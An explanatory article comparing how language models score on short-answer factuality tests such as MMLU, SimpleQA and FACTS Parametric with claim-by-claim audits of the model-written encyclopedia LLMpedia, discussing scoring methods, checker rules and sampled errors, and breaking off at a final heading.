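# How accurate are encyclopedia articles written by language models, compared with their scores on short-answer tests?

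## Two ways to measure whether a model gets facts right

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. In the process, it picks up many facts, which it can later write from memory, meaning without a search engine or document to draw on. What it writes is often right, but a false date reads as fluently as a true one, so researchers have developed ways to measure how often a model gets its facts right.

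Researchers mostly use two methods to measure whether a model gets facts right. In a short-answer test, they ask the model a fixed set of questions, each with one accepted answer, and count the right ones. The other method is to break a long text the model has written, such as an encyclopedia article, into separate statements and look each one up. Flagship models score above 90% on MMLU, a well-known short-answer test of general knowledge. But in *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory and compared a sample of its claims with Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported only 68.4% of them, even on subjects that have their own Wikipedia article.

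### Scoring a short-answer test

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and professional medicine. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for medical licensing exams. Each question has four options, labelled A to D. The examiner takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, and reports the share of answers that match the answer key.

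Blind guessing earns 25%, which slightly inflates even a high score. If a model either has the answer or picks at random, a score of 90% means it has the answer to about 87% of the questions. The test also isn't entirely about facts. One sample item involves counting the numbers in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100.

In other tests the model writes its answer out. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such test, OpenAI's SimpleQA, which has 4,326 questions. Wei and colleagues put much of their effort into making the answers easy to mark. Each question must have only one right answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" has at least two, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the question has to specify a city or a company. The answer must also stay the same over time. The question writer supplies a web page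 that supports the answer, a second person answers independently, and the question is kept only if the two agree. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are still faulty.

A language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct. Naming Weghorst and adding a hesitant guess at Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, because a wrong name counts even when it is hedged. "I don't know" is graded as not attempted. Numbers get some leeway. Under the grading rules of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a later version of the test, 119k is close enough to a right answer of 120k, but 113k is not.

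Each response is graded as right, wrong or declined, which allows two scores. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 50. It scores 30% on all the questions and 60% on the ones it attempted.

### Scoring an article

An article has no answer key, so whoever checks it has to find something to compare it with. In LLMpedia, a second language model, GPT-4.1-nano, does most of the checking.

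The checker first extracts up to ten atomic claims, which are short factual statements that each contain one piece of information and make sense alone, with the subject's name in place of "he" or "it". It skips opinions, hedged remarks and anything vague. Ten claims are only a sample, although Saeed and Razniewski write in their abstract of auditing every claim. LLMpedia's public audit page, *Factuality Evaluation*, lists 20,092 checked claims for 2,010 subjects, or about ten each, while GPT-5-mini's first 120,000 articles average 885 words. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) counted about 35 facts in the average ChatGPT biography of around 155 words. If encyclopedia articles are equally dense, one of 885 words contains around 200 facts.

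The software then searches for a reference text using only the subject's name, so the content of the model's article can't bias the search toward evidence that supports it. If Wikipedia covers the subject, the reference text is the full Wikipedia article. A separate round of checking excludes Wikipedia and its copies and uses up to three web pages per subject, mainly from a list of 133 vetted sites such as Britannica, government agencies and scientific journals.

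The checker then compares each claim with the reference text and gives one of three verdicts:

- **Supported**: the reference text states the claim, or the claim follows directly from it.
- **Refuted**: the reference text contains a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim.
- **Unverifiable**: anything else, including a reference text that covers the claim only in part. (The papers label this verdict "insufficient".)

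The checker's instructions use a school as an example. The claim that the school opened in 1920 is refuted if the evidence gives 1850 as the opening date, and unverifiable if the evidence includes only that the school is in Paris and teaches art. A missing fact never counts as a refutation, even if its absence from the reference text is surprising.

Four figures follow from the verdicts:

- True rate = supported claims ÷ all checked claims
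- False rate = refuted claims ÷ all checked claims
- Unverifiable rate = unverifiable claims ÷ all checked claims
- Precision = supported claims ÷ (supported claims + refuted claims)

The first three add up to 100%. Precision excludes unverifiable claims, so it can be very high even on a page where almost none of the claims can be checked against the reference text.

*LLMPEDIA* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), a companion paper about the project's public website, includes the example of GPT-5-mini's page on the Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference for research on language and computers. The checker drew ten claims from the page. Wikipedia supported four, refuted none and left six open. The true rate is thus 4/10, or 40%, the false rate is zero, the unverifiable rate is 60%, and precision is 4/4, or 100%. The checker then found support on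 the curated web pages for five of the six open claims, so nine of the ten now had a source, although the article had not changed.

LLMpedia's article *Annual Meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics* contains a mistake despite its 100% precision. Its summary box gives 1962 as the year of the first meeting, but the association was founded in 1962 and held its first annual meeting in 1963. The checker refuted none of the article's claims, so it either did not include that date in the ten claims it sampled, found no evidence against it, or wrongly accepted it.

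Saeed and Razniewski calculate each rate article by article and then average over the articles. Because every page has ten claims, this gives the same true rate as pooling all the claims. It does affect precision, because a page on which Wikipedia supports or refutes only four claims counts as much as one on which it supports or refutes all ten. For example, the ACL page has four supported claims and none refuted, so its precision is 100%. An imaginary page with nine claims supported and one refuted would have a precision of 90%. The average of the two is 95%, whereas pooling the claims gives 13 out of 14, or 93%.

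### Who picks the claims

In a short-answer test, the examiner chooses the questions and makes sure beforehand that each has an answer. SimpleQA's question writers discarded any question for which two people could not find the same answer, so none can come out as unverifiable. When a model writes an article, the model determines which claims appear, and nobody has made sure that a reference text covers them.

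As a result, much of the ACL page consists of long lists of names. According to the article, the program chairs have historically included people from the University of Edinburgh and Johns Hopkins, and attendees include startups from incubators linked to Y Combinator. These statements may well be true, but no examiner would base a question on them, because it would have no single answer. It would also be a little strange for Wikipedia to record them.

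Both methods have a third outcome besides right and wrong, but it means something different in each. "Not attempted" in SimpleQA means that the model declined to answer. "Unverifiable" in an audit means that the model made a claim, perhaps without hedging, that could not be confirmed or refuted from the reference text. SimpleQA's score on attempted questions and LLMpedia's precision are therefore calculated in similar ways, but the first excludes questions the model declined to answer, while the second excludes claims it made.

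Saeed and Razniewski see the main weakness of short-answer tests as covering only what somebody thought to ask. They call this availability bias, after the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. That seems right, but short-answer tests don't always make a model look more accurate than its articles do. Examiners can choose hard questions, as Wei and colleagues did by keeping only those that at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models had got wrong. A model writing an article can stick to familiar topics, and an audit of this kind doesn't penalize omissions. Wei and colleagues chose short questions because they are much easier to mark, and say it is still unknown whether doing well on them carries over to long answers full of facts.

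Human-written articles also contain claims that fail this kind of check. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) examined Wikipedia articles about notable people and found that about 20% of the claims in the opening sections had no support in the body of the same article. About 27% of the annotated claims in the body had no support in the publicly accessible sources that the article cites. These figures are not directly comparable with LLMpedia's, because the Wikipedia study checked claims against different reference texts, including sources that the articles themselves cite. Still, they suggest that 100% is the wrong standard for an audit of this kind.

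### From FActScore to VeriScore

Claim-by-claim checking of model-written text took its present form in 2023, with FActScore. Min and colleagues had found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so they wanted a finer measure than marking whole sentences true or false. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Human workers split each biography into atomic facts, starting from a language model's draft, and other workers checked the facts against English Wikipedia. The score is the average share of a biography's facts that Wikipedia supports, excluding refusals to answer. Facts marked as irrelevant count toward the total but not as supported. ChatGPT scored 58%.

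FActScore labels each relevant fact as supported or not supported, and the second label includes both facts that Wikipedia contradicts and facts that it doesn't mention. Min and colleagues rechecked 30 facts that their workers had marked as not supported, all from PerplexityAI, a system with web search. In 13 cases, a single sentence in Wikipedia contradicted the fact. In another seven, they had to read the whole page to see the problem, often because the page left out something it would be expected to include. One of these was a statement that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charities, which his page does not mention. Under LLMpedia's rules, that claim would be unverifiable.

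Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a language model judges each fact against passages from Wikipedia. For each of the three systems, the best variant came within two percentage points of the human score. Overall scores can agree even when individual judgments are wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out. Min and colleagues warn that the automatic version is less dependable on individual facts.

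Wikipedia is a reasonable reference for biographies but a poor one for many other subjects. In 2024, Jerry Wei, Chengrun Yang and colleagues released SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which looks for evidence through Google Search instead. SAFE also rewrites vague claims so that they stand alone, and drops those it classifies as irrelevant. The researchers added a correction for length, since a model could otherwise score perfectly with one safe sentence. The corrected score is the harmonic mean of two percentages, the share of an answer's facts that are supported and its progress toward a target number of supported facts, K. If K is 20 and an answer contains ten facts, all supported, it gets 100% on the first and 50% on the second, for a score of 67%. The score depends heavily on K. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo scores 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178.

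Later in 2024, Song, Kim and Iyyer objected in *VERISCORE* that FActScore and SAFE extract everything in a text, whether or not it can be checked. SAFE's claims included "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping statements about a single Napoleonic museum. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, meaning specific events or states, and then searches Google for each one. Human raters who compared the two sets of claims preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments.

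Song and colleagues also defined three outcomes for a claim: supported, contradicted and inconclusive. They had people judge 320 claims against the search results. The judges found 176 supported (55%), nine contradicted (2.8%) and 135 inconclusive (about 42%). Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into one, "unsupported", for all their later experiments, so VeriScore has only two verdicts in practice. Saeed and Razniewski cite VeriScore as the model for their own three verdicts, but they report all three separately. Doing the same with the 320 claims gives a true rate of 55% and a precision of 95%.

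Later work has mostly tried to make scoring faster. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) estimated that VeriScore needs about 60 calls to models and search engines, and about 100 seconds, to score one 14-sentence answer. They trained a small model to extract and judge all the claims in one pass, again with two verdicts, which made the process 6.6 times faster. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the original VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker.

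The meaning of "precision" varies between papers. FActScore, VeriScore and *Only Say What You Know* define it as the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims extracted, which Saeed and Razniewski call the true rate. By that older definition, the ACL page has a precision of 40% when checked against Wikipedia.

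## An audit of a million articles written from memory

For LLMpedia, Saeed and Razniewski chose only the first subject. GPT-5-mini wrote an article about it, software collected the names the model had linked, and those names became the next subjects. Razniewski's group had already used this method to collect shorter statements. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) drew 101 million facts about 2.9 million subjects from GPT-4o-mini, an earlier OpenAI model. Each fact was a triple, meaning two things and the relation between them. LLMpedia collects full articles instead, which are closer to what people get when they ask a chatbot about something.

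### From one article to a million

The first subject was Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the US government's scientific research during the Second World War. Every subject goes through the same steps:

1. The model proposes an outline, usually six or seven section headings that suit the subject.
2. It writes the article under exactly those headings, with a summary box where appropriate, and marks names as links.
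3. Software extracts the links and removes any that match an existing subject, ignoring capital letters and punctuation.
4. The model goes through the remaining names and keeps those that deserve an article of their own. It rejects general words such as "engineer" and offshoots such as "History of Vannevar Bush".
5. Software looks for different names with nearly the same meaning, such as "Deutschland" and "Germany". It converts each name into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If two lists are very similar (above 0.90 on a scale that tops out at 1), the model decides whether the names refer to the same thing.

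The remaining names go into a queue. The model writes about every subject one link away from Bush before moving on to those two links away, and so on.

LLMpedia's article on Vannevar Bush has 77 links, of which 58 reached the queue of subjects. Those 58 articles led to 2,344 new subjects, which led to 40,923 more. By the end of the run, GPT-5-mini had written 1,008,947 articles, and about 96% of the subjects in the queue were at least four links from Bush. The run's 70.2 million links produced only 1.06 million subjects, mainly because most links pointed to something already in the queue.

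The filters still let duplicates through. LLMpedia has at least three articles about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. One is under the meeting's full name, and the others are *ACL (conference)*, which the model reached from an article on Siri Inc., and *ACL (computational linguistics)*. All three put the first meeting in 1962 instead of 1963, so the model seems to have learned the wrong date.

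No step checks whether a subject exists. Saeed and Razniewski warn in their companion paper that the model may have invented some subjects or combined several real things into one.

Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run, also started from Bush and wrote about 120,000 articles each. (The DeepSeek model is V3-0324 in the main paper but V3.2, a later release, on LLMpedia's home page.) The project spent about $3,500 on OpenAI's models for writing, checking and trial runs.

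### The instructions to the model

GPT-5-mini has to write several sections about a village even if it learned only three facts about the place in training. So it matters how much of the article reflects what the model learned and how much reflects its instructions.

Saeed and Razniewski ran the models at temperature 0, a setting at which a model always picks the most probable next word. If a model gives one founding year a probability of 30% and the next most likely year 25%, it writes the first, and unless it adds a hedge, the reader can't tell that the choice was close. The researchers also generated each article only once, so a model may be able to produce facts that are missing from its article.

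GPT-5-mini can reason in hidden text before it answers. The researchers set this reasoning to its minimum, which helped in their own trials. They compared eight combinations of settings, checking 500 articles for each. With the instructions they chose, a larger reasoning budget lowered the true rate from 89.5% to 84.6% and raised the false rate from 4.5% to 8.2%. They suspect that longer reasoning adds speculative detail.

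The trial rates aren't comparable with the main audit's. Each trial run had only 5,000 articles, so its subjects were probably closer to Bush and better documented. The trial rates also probably predate the revised rules for refuting a claim, because they didn't change between the first and revised versions of the paper, while the main verdict rates did.

In the trials, when the model first wrote a fact sheet with a confidence score for each fact and then based the article on it, the true rate rose from 89.5% to 93.0% and the unverifiable rate fell from 6.0% to 3.4%. LLMpedia rejected this option, which would have added about a third to the cost of writing, or roughly $850 per million articles. At least a little of its unverifiable material therefore comes from a decision about money and convenience.

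The demands for length and links probably matter more. The target is about 716 words, the average for a Wikipedia article, whether the subject is famous or obscure. The model must include 50 to 100 different links for a famous subject and 15 to 30 for a lesser-known one, with at least three to five in every sentence. These demands conflict for lesser-known subjects, because an article of 716 words has perhaps 30 sentences, and three links in each makes 90. GPT-5-mini seems to have followed the demand for more links, since its articles average about 70 even though most of their subjects are far from famous.

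Every link has to be a proper name, so articles must name people, places, organisations and the like to meet the quota. For example, LLMpedia's article on Nupedia, the expert-reviewed online encyclopedia that Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger ran before Wikipedia, has 81 links. Nupedia's founders supposedly recruited editors and advisers from Harvard, Stanford, MIT, Oxford and Microsoft Research. The article likens their review process to procedures at Elsevier, Springer Nature and Oxford University Press. It also mentions comparisons with GitHub, "then still nascent", but GitHub launched in 2008, five years after Nupedia closed.

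The Bush article has similar padding. Bush supposedly encountered networks of the "emerging" Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers during his education, but the institute was founded in 1963, when he was in his seventies. A list of people who shared Bush's views on science policy includes Bush himself, followed by "(do not link)". The instructions forbid linking an article to its own subject, and part of that rule apparently ended up in the text.

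Other mistakes have nothing to do with a quota, because they concern facts that any biography would include. The same article says Bush was born in Searsport, Maine, and died in Arlington County, Virginia. He was born in Everett and died in Belmont, both in Massachusetts.

The default writing style includes the instruction "Acknowledge uncertainty where it exists", and the checker skips hedged remarks, so a cautious sentence wouldn't count against the model. But the instructions don't cover what to do with a subject the model has learned little about, or include the option of writing a short article.

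The settings therefore very likely push GPT-5-mini to make more claims than it can recall accurately. The size of this effect is hard to estimate because none of the eight trials asked for fewer links or let the model choose the length. In four trials, the model gave each link a confidence score, which changed the true rate by 0.2 points when the other settings matched the main run. But the link quota stayed the same, and the score measured how closely a name belonged with the subject, not whether the sentence around it was true.

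### The random sample

For the revised version of the paper, Saeed and Razniewski drew 1,000 articles at random from the full GPT-5-mini run for the checker to audit. The checker used Wikipedia as the reference text when Wikipedia had an article on the subject, and web pages when it didn't.

| | On Wikipedia | Not on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects in the sample | 567 | 433 |
| Subjects with a usable reference text | 567 | 311 |
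| True rate | 68.4% | 57.6% |
| False rate | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Unverifiable rate | 30.5% | 41.8% |
| Precision | 97.1% | 98.3% |

At ten claims per article, the Wikipedia column represents roughly 3,900 supported claims, 1,700 unverifiable ones and about 70 refuted ones. Refutations are just as rare in LLMpedia's public audit, which adds articles selected by their distance from Bush. Of its 32,868 verdicts, 254 (0.8%) are refutations. Many claims have two verdicts because the checker compared them with both Wikipedia and the web. The checker's rules probably explain much of the low false rate, since the first version of the paper reported 9.8%.

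The web column needs more caution because the software fetches pages only from sites that it scores at least 60 out of 100 for quality. It scores 133 sites individually, giving Britannica 100 and the health site WebMD 72. Any other address ending in .edu, .gov or .org gets 70 and qualifies, while other secure sites get 35 and don't. A local band or small manufacturer that appears only on ordinary commercial sites may therefore have no reference text.

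The software found nothing usable for 122 subjects. Saeed and Razniewski exclude these from the rates and acknowledge that this may bias the results toward better-documented subjects. For the other 878 subjects, the software rated about 65% of claims as true. If every claim about the missing 122 counts as unverifiable, the share drops to about 57%.

In the random sample, the share of supported claims was almost 11 points lower for subjects without a Wikipedia article (57.6%) than for subjects with one (68.4%), but most of that gap could come from a difference in reference texts. The checker compared the first group with web pages and the second with Wikipedia. For a comparison with Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, GPT-5-mini also wrote articles for about 1,000 of Wikipedia's most-edited titles, and the checker compared those articles with both kinds of reference. Wikipedia supported 86.0%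 of the claims and the web pages supported 76.3%. Because the articles were the same, that difference of almost 10 points comes from the reference texts.

### Three topics and three editorial stances

The main run mixes every kind of subject, and each model ends up covering different ones. To compare the models on more equal terms, Saeed and Razniewski also ran all three on ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia. Each of these runs started from a list of subjects on the topic, and the model could link only to things connected with that topic.

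They repeated every run with three personas, which are instructions to write from a particular editorial stance. The neutral persona calls for an evidence-based style, the left-leaning one for a focus on structural inequality and marginalised perspectives, and the conservative one for an emphasis on tradition and established institutions. Three topics, three models and three personas make 27 runs of about 1,000 articles each. The checker examined a sample from each run that included 54 to 90 subjects covered by Wikipedia.

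The table averages the three personas.

| Topic | Model | True rate | False rate | Unverifiable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Babylon | GPT-5-mini | 80.7% | 0.5% | 18.8% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 73.5% | 1.8% | 24.6% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 68.7% | 2.9% | 28.4% |
| US civil rights | GPT-5-mini | 87.7% | 1.5% | 10.9% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 80.3% | 2.3% | 17.4% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 75.5% | 2.4% | 22.2% |
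| Dutch colonisation | GPT-5-mini | 76.1% | 0.8% | 23.1% |
| | DeepSeek-V3 | 72.8% | 2.3% | 24.9% |
| | Llama-3.3-70B | 62.3% | 2.6% | 35.1% |

GPT-5-mini ranks first on every topic and Llama ranks last. Most of the gap between them comes from claims that Wikipedia neither confirms nor contradicts. On civil rights, for example, Llama's rate of unverifiable claims is 11 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, while its rate of false claims is less than one point higher.

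This suggests that some of the unverifiable claims are false. If they were all true facts that Wikipedia omits, Llama would have to produce more such facts than GPT-5-mini while also making more outright mistakes, which seems unlikely. A simpler explanation is that a weaker model more often fills space with plausible guesses. But Llama may also just include more peripheral facts, and these rates can't rule that out.

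GPT-5-mini's unverifiable rates in the topic runs, between 11% and 23%, are well below the 30.5% in the random sample. The instructions for the topic runs set a lower link quota, 30 to 50 for well-known subjects and 8 to 15 for obscure ones, which might have reduced the padding. The subjects also stay much closer to a well-documented starting point. In LLMpedia's *Collection Summary* for one of GPT-5-mini's 1,000-article collections, no article is more than three links from the starting point. Because the quota and the subjects both changed, we can't separate their effects from this comparison.

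The personas changed the wording. Saeed and Razniewski measured this without a language model, by counting words from fixed lists in articles about the same subject. In articles on Dutch colonisation, words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" appeared about 5.6 more times per 1,000 words under the left-leaning persona than under the conservative one. In the civil rights articles, Malcolm X was mentioned more under the left-leaning persona and Lincoln more under the conservative one. After a correction for the number of tests, 37 of 648 comparisons showed a clear difference. The lists are crude. For example, the conservative list for civil rights includes "king" and "church", which would appear in almost any article about Martin Luther King.

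Within the same model and topic, precision differs by at most 3.6 points between any two personas. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that a persona changes what an article emphasises but not how often it is right.

That conclusion depends on leaving out the unverifiable claims. In DeepSeek's articles on Babylon, 20.0% of claims are unverifiable under the conservative persona and 33.5% under the neutral one. The true rate, which is the share of claims a reader could confirm, falls from 79.0% to 63.8%, while precision falls by only 3.5 points. Some of this could be chance, as each figure rests on fewer than 100 articles and the personas also lead the model to different subjects. The neutral articles were the shortest of DeepSeek's three sets, at 600 words on average, so length is unlikely to explain the difference.

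### Availability bias

Flagship models score above 90% on MMLU, and 68.4% is more than 21 points lower. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the gap to availability bias, an idea Tversky and Kahneman introduced in the 1970s to describe how people judge something to be common when examples come to mind easily. Saeed and Razniewski argue that examiners ask about the subjects that occur to them, models do well on those subjects, and people then take the score as a measure of the model's general knowledge. On their institute's website, they call the gap "structural" for this reason.

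The evidence supports part of this. When a model chooses its own subjects, it includes many that an examiner would be unlikely to list. In the random sample, 43% of the subjects have no Wikipedia article, and only 7.3% of the subjects in the three models' first 120,000 articles are common to all three. No fixed test could cover all these subjects. But without a comparison between LLMpedia's subjects and MMLU's questions, we don't know what share of the subjects MMLU misses.

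The argument also requires models to be less reliable on the subjects that examiners overlook, and the evidence for this is less clear. The checker confirms a smaller share of claims about lesser-known subjects, but it doesn't refute many more of them. Reference texts on obscure subjects are often short, so they can't confirm or contradict much. A model that invented half its details and a model that knew obscure subjects very well could both get a high unverifiable rate and a low false rate.

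In their companion paper, Saeed and Razniewski describe the model's main failure as "silence, not error". This wording is odd because the model did make the claims, and they are missing from the reference text. Saeed and Razniewski also interpret the unverifiable claims in two incompatible ways. In the abstract, they call them "long-tail knowledge or plausible hallucination, the evidence cannot tell". Later, they treat the rise in unverifiable claims at greater distances from Bush as a sign that the model has obscure knowledge that outside evidence doesn't cover. The abstract is right, since the audit doesn't show whether these claims are knowledge or hallucination.

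The audit also cannot show that the choice of questions causes the gap, because LLMpedia and MMLU differ in too many other ways. In MMLU, the model sees the right answer among the options, while for an article it starts with only a title. MMLU answers also can't be classed as unverifiable. Finally, the 90% score comes from flagship models, whereas GPT-5-mini is smaller and cheaper.

Whether GPT-5-mini's articles score higher or lower than its MMLU answers depends on how the unverifiable claims are counted. Without them, its precision is 97.1%, which is higher than the MMLU score. If they were all false, 68.4% of its claims about Wikipedia-covered subjects would be true. That figure would be 90% if roughly seven in ten of them were true, and about 99% if they all were. To measure the effect of the choice of questions, researchers would have to control for the other differences, for example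 by asking the same model for the same facts in short answers and in articles.

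## What short-answer tests report

GPT-5-mini's own MMLU score would make a better comparison for its articles than the flagship models' scores that Saeed and Razniewski used, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have published one. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores only on translated versions of MMLU, and only for two larger models in the GPT-5 family.

GPT-5-mini's scores on other tests of knowledge range from 5% to 83%. The true rate of its articles is 68.4%, so they look less accurate than its answers on some tests and far more accurate than its answers on others.

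### Multiple-choice tests

The nearest substitute for MMLU is MMLU-Pro, a harder version with 12,000 questions and ten answer options instead of four. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ran it on GPT-5-mini at different levels of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model reasons before answering. GPT-5-mini scored 77.5% at minimal effort, the level LLMpedia used, according to Dataconomy's *GPT-5 mini (minimal)*, which republishes the company's results but prints this one as "775%". It scored 82.8% at medium effort, the default, according to LLMBase's *GPT-5 mini (medium)*.

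Some of those points come from lucky guesses, and a simple formula removes them. Suppose a model knows a share *k* of the answers on MMLU and picks blindly among the four options for the rest. Its score *s* is then:

*s* = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 0.25

Solving for *k* gives:

*k* = (*s* − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

If a blind guess is right one time in four, correcting a score of 90% for guessing gives (0.90 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 87%. On MMLU-Pro, a blind guess is right one time in ten, so GPT-5-mini's 77.5% becomes (0.775 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 75%. The correction lowers each score by about three points, far too little to explain a 21-point gap.

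Models can improve their guesses by ruling out options. A model that could always rule out two of MMLU's wrong options, and guessed between the other two, would need to know only 80% of the answers to score about 90%. The options also help a model that half remembers something, because recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it without one, as a model must when it writes an article.

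MMLU-Pro scores also depend on reasoning. The effort setting doesn't change which facts GPT-5-mini learned, but raising it from minimal to medium added about five points on MMLU-Pro. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 very hard science questions, its score rose from 68.7% to 80.3%. Extra reasoning may help a model retrieve a fact it learned only weakly, but it can't supply one the model never learned. Part of the gain probably comes from working answers out, which helps much less with a fact like a village's founding date. In LLMpedia's trials, a larger reasoning budget lowered the true rate.

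The effort setting matters when comparing any of these scores. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the full-size GPT-5, run at minimal effort, performed about as well as the older GPT-4.1. Companies usually advertise results at high effort, so a published score can overstate what the same model knows or can work out under LLMpedia's settings.

### Questions that models get wrong

Wei and colleagues created SimpleQA because the best models already scored very high on older tests such as TriviaQA. They designed it to produce low scores by including only questions that an OpenAI model had answered incorrectly at least once. Both GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's main model at the time, and Anthropic's Claude scored below 50%.

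This kind of filter can lower a score considerably. For example, a model might correctly answer 800 of 1,000 questions, a score of 80%. Suppose the examiners then remove every question that a second, similar model answers correctly, which leaves 200. If the first model answers 60 of those correctly, its score falls to 30%, even though the model has not changed.

Without web access, GPT-5-mini answered 22% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, according to OpenAI's system card, which lists the model as gpt-5-thinking-mini. It therefore declined to answer about 52%, and it got about 46% of the questions it attempted right.

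A team at Google later found other problems with SimpleQA. For example, 119 of its questions were about the founding of Colombian municipalities, and a third of all its questions asked for a date. For *SimpleQA Verified*, the team removed near-duplicates, rebalanced the topics, and corrected or dropped questions whose sources disagreed, which left 1,073 questions. Correcting a test tends to make it easier, since models can't reliably match wrong answers in the key. The team then dropped another 73 questions that leading models had all answered correctly, to leave developers room for improvement. This step alone lowered the combined score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 58.4 to 55.6.

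GPT-5-mini got 17.3% of the remaining 1,000 questions right at its default settings. It declined to answer 59.6% and got 42.8% of its attempts right. Models with search tools get nearly all of the questions right, so the difficulty is in recalling the facts rather than finding them.

Google's FACTS suite includes a similar test called FACTS Parametric. ("Parametric" knowledge is what a model has stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe how they chose its 2,104 questions:

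1. They collected questions that reflect the interests of many users, and favoured the least common topics among them.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered each question with the help of a search engine, and they kept the questions whose answers had support from Wikipedia.
3. Five open-weight models tried to answer from memory, and the researchers kept only the questions that all five got wrong.
4. Three people checked each remaining question and answer, and found a Wikipedia page that confirmed it.

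One of the questions asks who played harmonica on the theme song of the American television series *The Rockford Files* (the answer is Tommy Morgan). Another asks for the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene.

GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 67.6%. When it answered, it was right about half the time. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, answered 76.4% correctly. Google's models may have had a small advantage, because one of them drafted the reference answers and graded the responses. But the ranking stayed the same when Cheng and colleagues used a panel of graders from three companies.

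FACTS Parametric is especially useful for interpreting LLMpedia because Wikipedia contains every answer. An unverifiable claim in an LLMpedia article may be a true fact that Wikipedia omits, but a missed question on FACTS Parametric can't be explained that way. GPT-5-mini evidently can't recall many facts that Wikipedia states, at least when the question is so obscure that five other models fail to answer it. Because the questions were filtered this way, the score doesn't show what share of all the facts in Wikipedia GPT-5-mini could recall.

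Humanity's Last Exam is harder still, with 2,500 expert-vetted questions from mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. GPT-5-mini scored 5% at minimal effort, according to Dataconomy, and 16.7% at high effort, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). Like MMLU, the exam mixes reasoning with recall, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the facts.

### Wrong answers and refusals

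MMLU has no penalty for wrong answers and no option to decline a question. The newer tests let a model decline, but they differ in how much credit they give for it.

SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Parametric both report SimpleQA's two scores, one for all questions and one for attempted questions, along with their harmonic mean (the "combined score" above). SimpleQA Verified also has stricter rules for hedging than the original SimpleQA. If a response lists several possible answers, the grader judges the one the response finally settles on. A response that doesn't settle on one counts as not attempted, so a model can't earn credit by listing guesses.

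Artificial Analysis penalises wrong answers more directly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system running on GPT-5 writes the questions from authoritative sources, then revises or discards the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to ask for a Privy Council case from 2020. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favour OpenAI's models.

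The instructions tell the model that admitting it doesn't know is better than giving a wrong answer. A grader then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, for instance, "25" is partially correct. Three scores follow:

- Accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

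The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model failed to get right, so a model with very few failures can still have a high rate. OpenAI uses the same name for the share of wrong answers among all questions.

Applying these formulas to OpenAI's SimpleQA results shows how much the scoring matters. The table compares GPT-5-mini with o4-mini, the model it replaced.

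| SimpleQA, no web access | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Incorrect | 26% | 75% |
| Not attempted | 52% | 1% |
| Correct, as a share of attempts | 46% | 24% |
| Net score | −4 | −51 |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis' definition) | 33% | 99% |

GPT-5-mini has slightly lower accuracy than o4-mini but scores much better on every other measure, because it declines to answer about half the questions, whereas o4-mini nearly always guesses. The two models may well store a similar number of facts.

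Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would get a net score of zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. Only three models scored above zero when the test came out in November 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at high effort and xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%.

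### Current models

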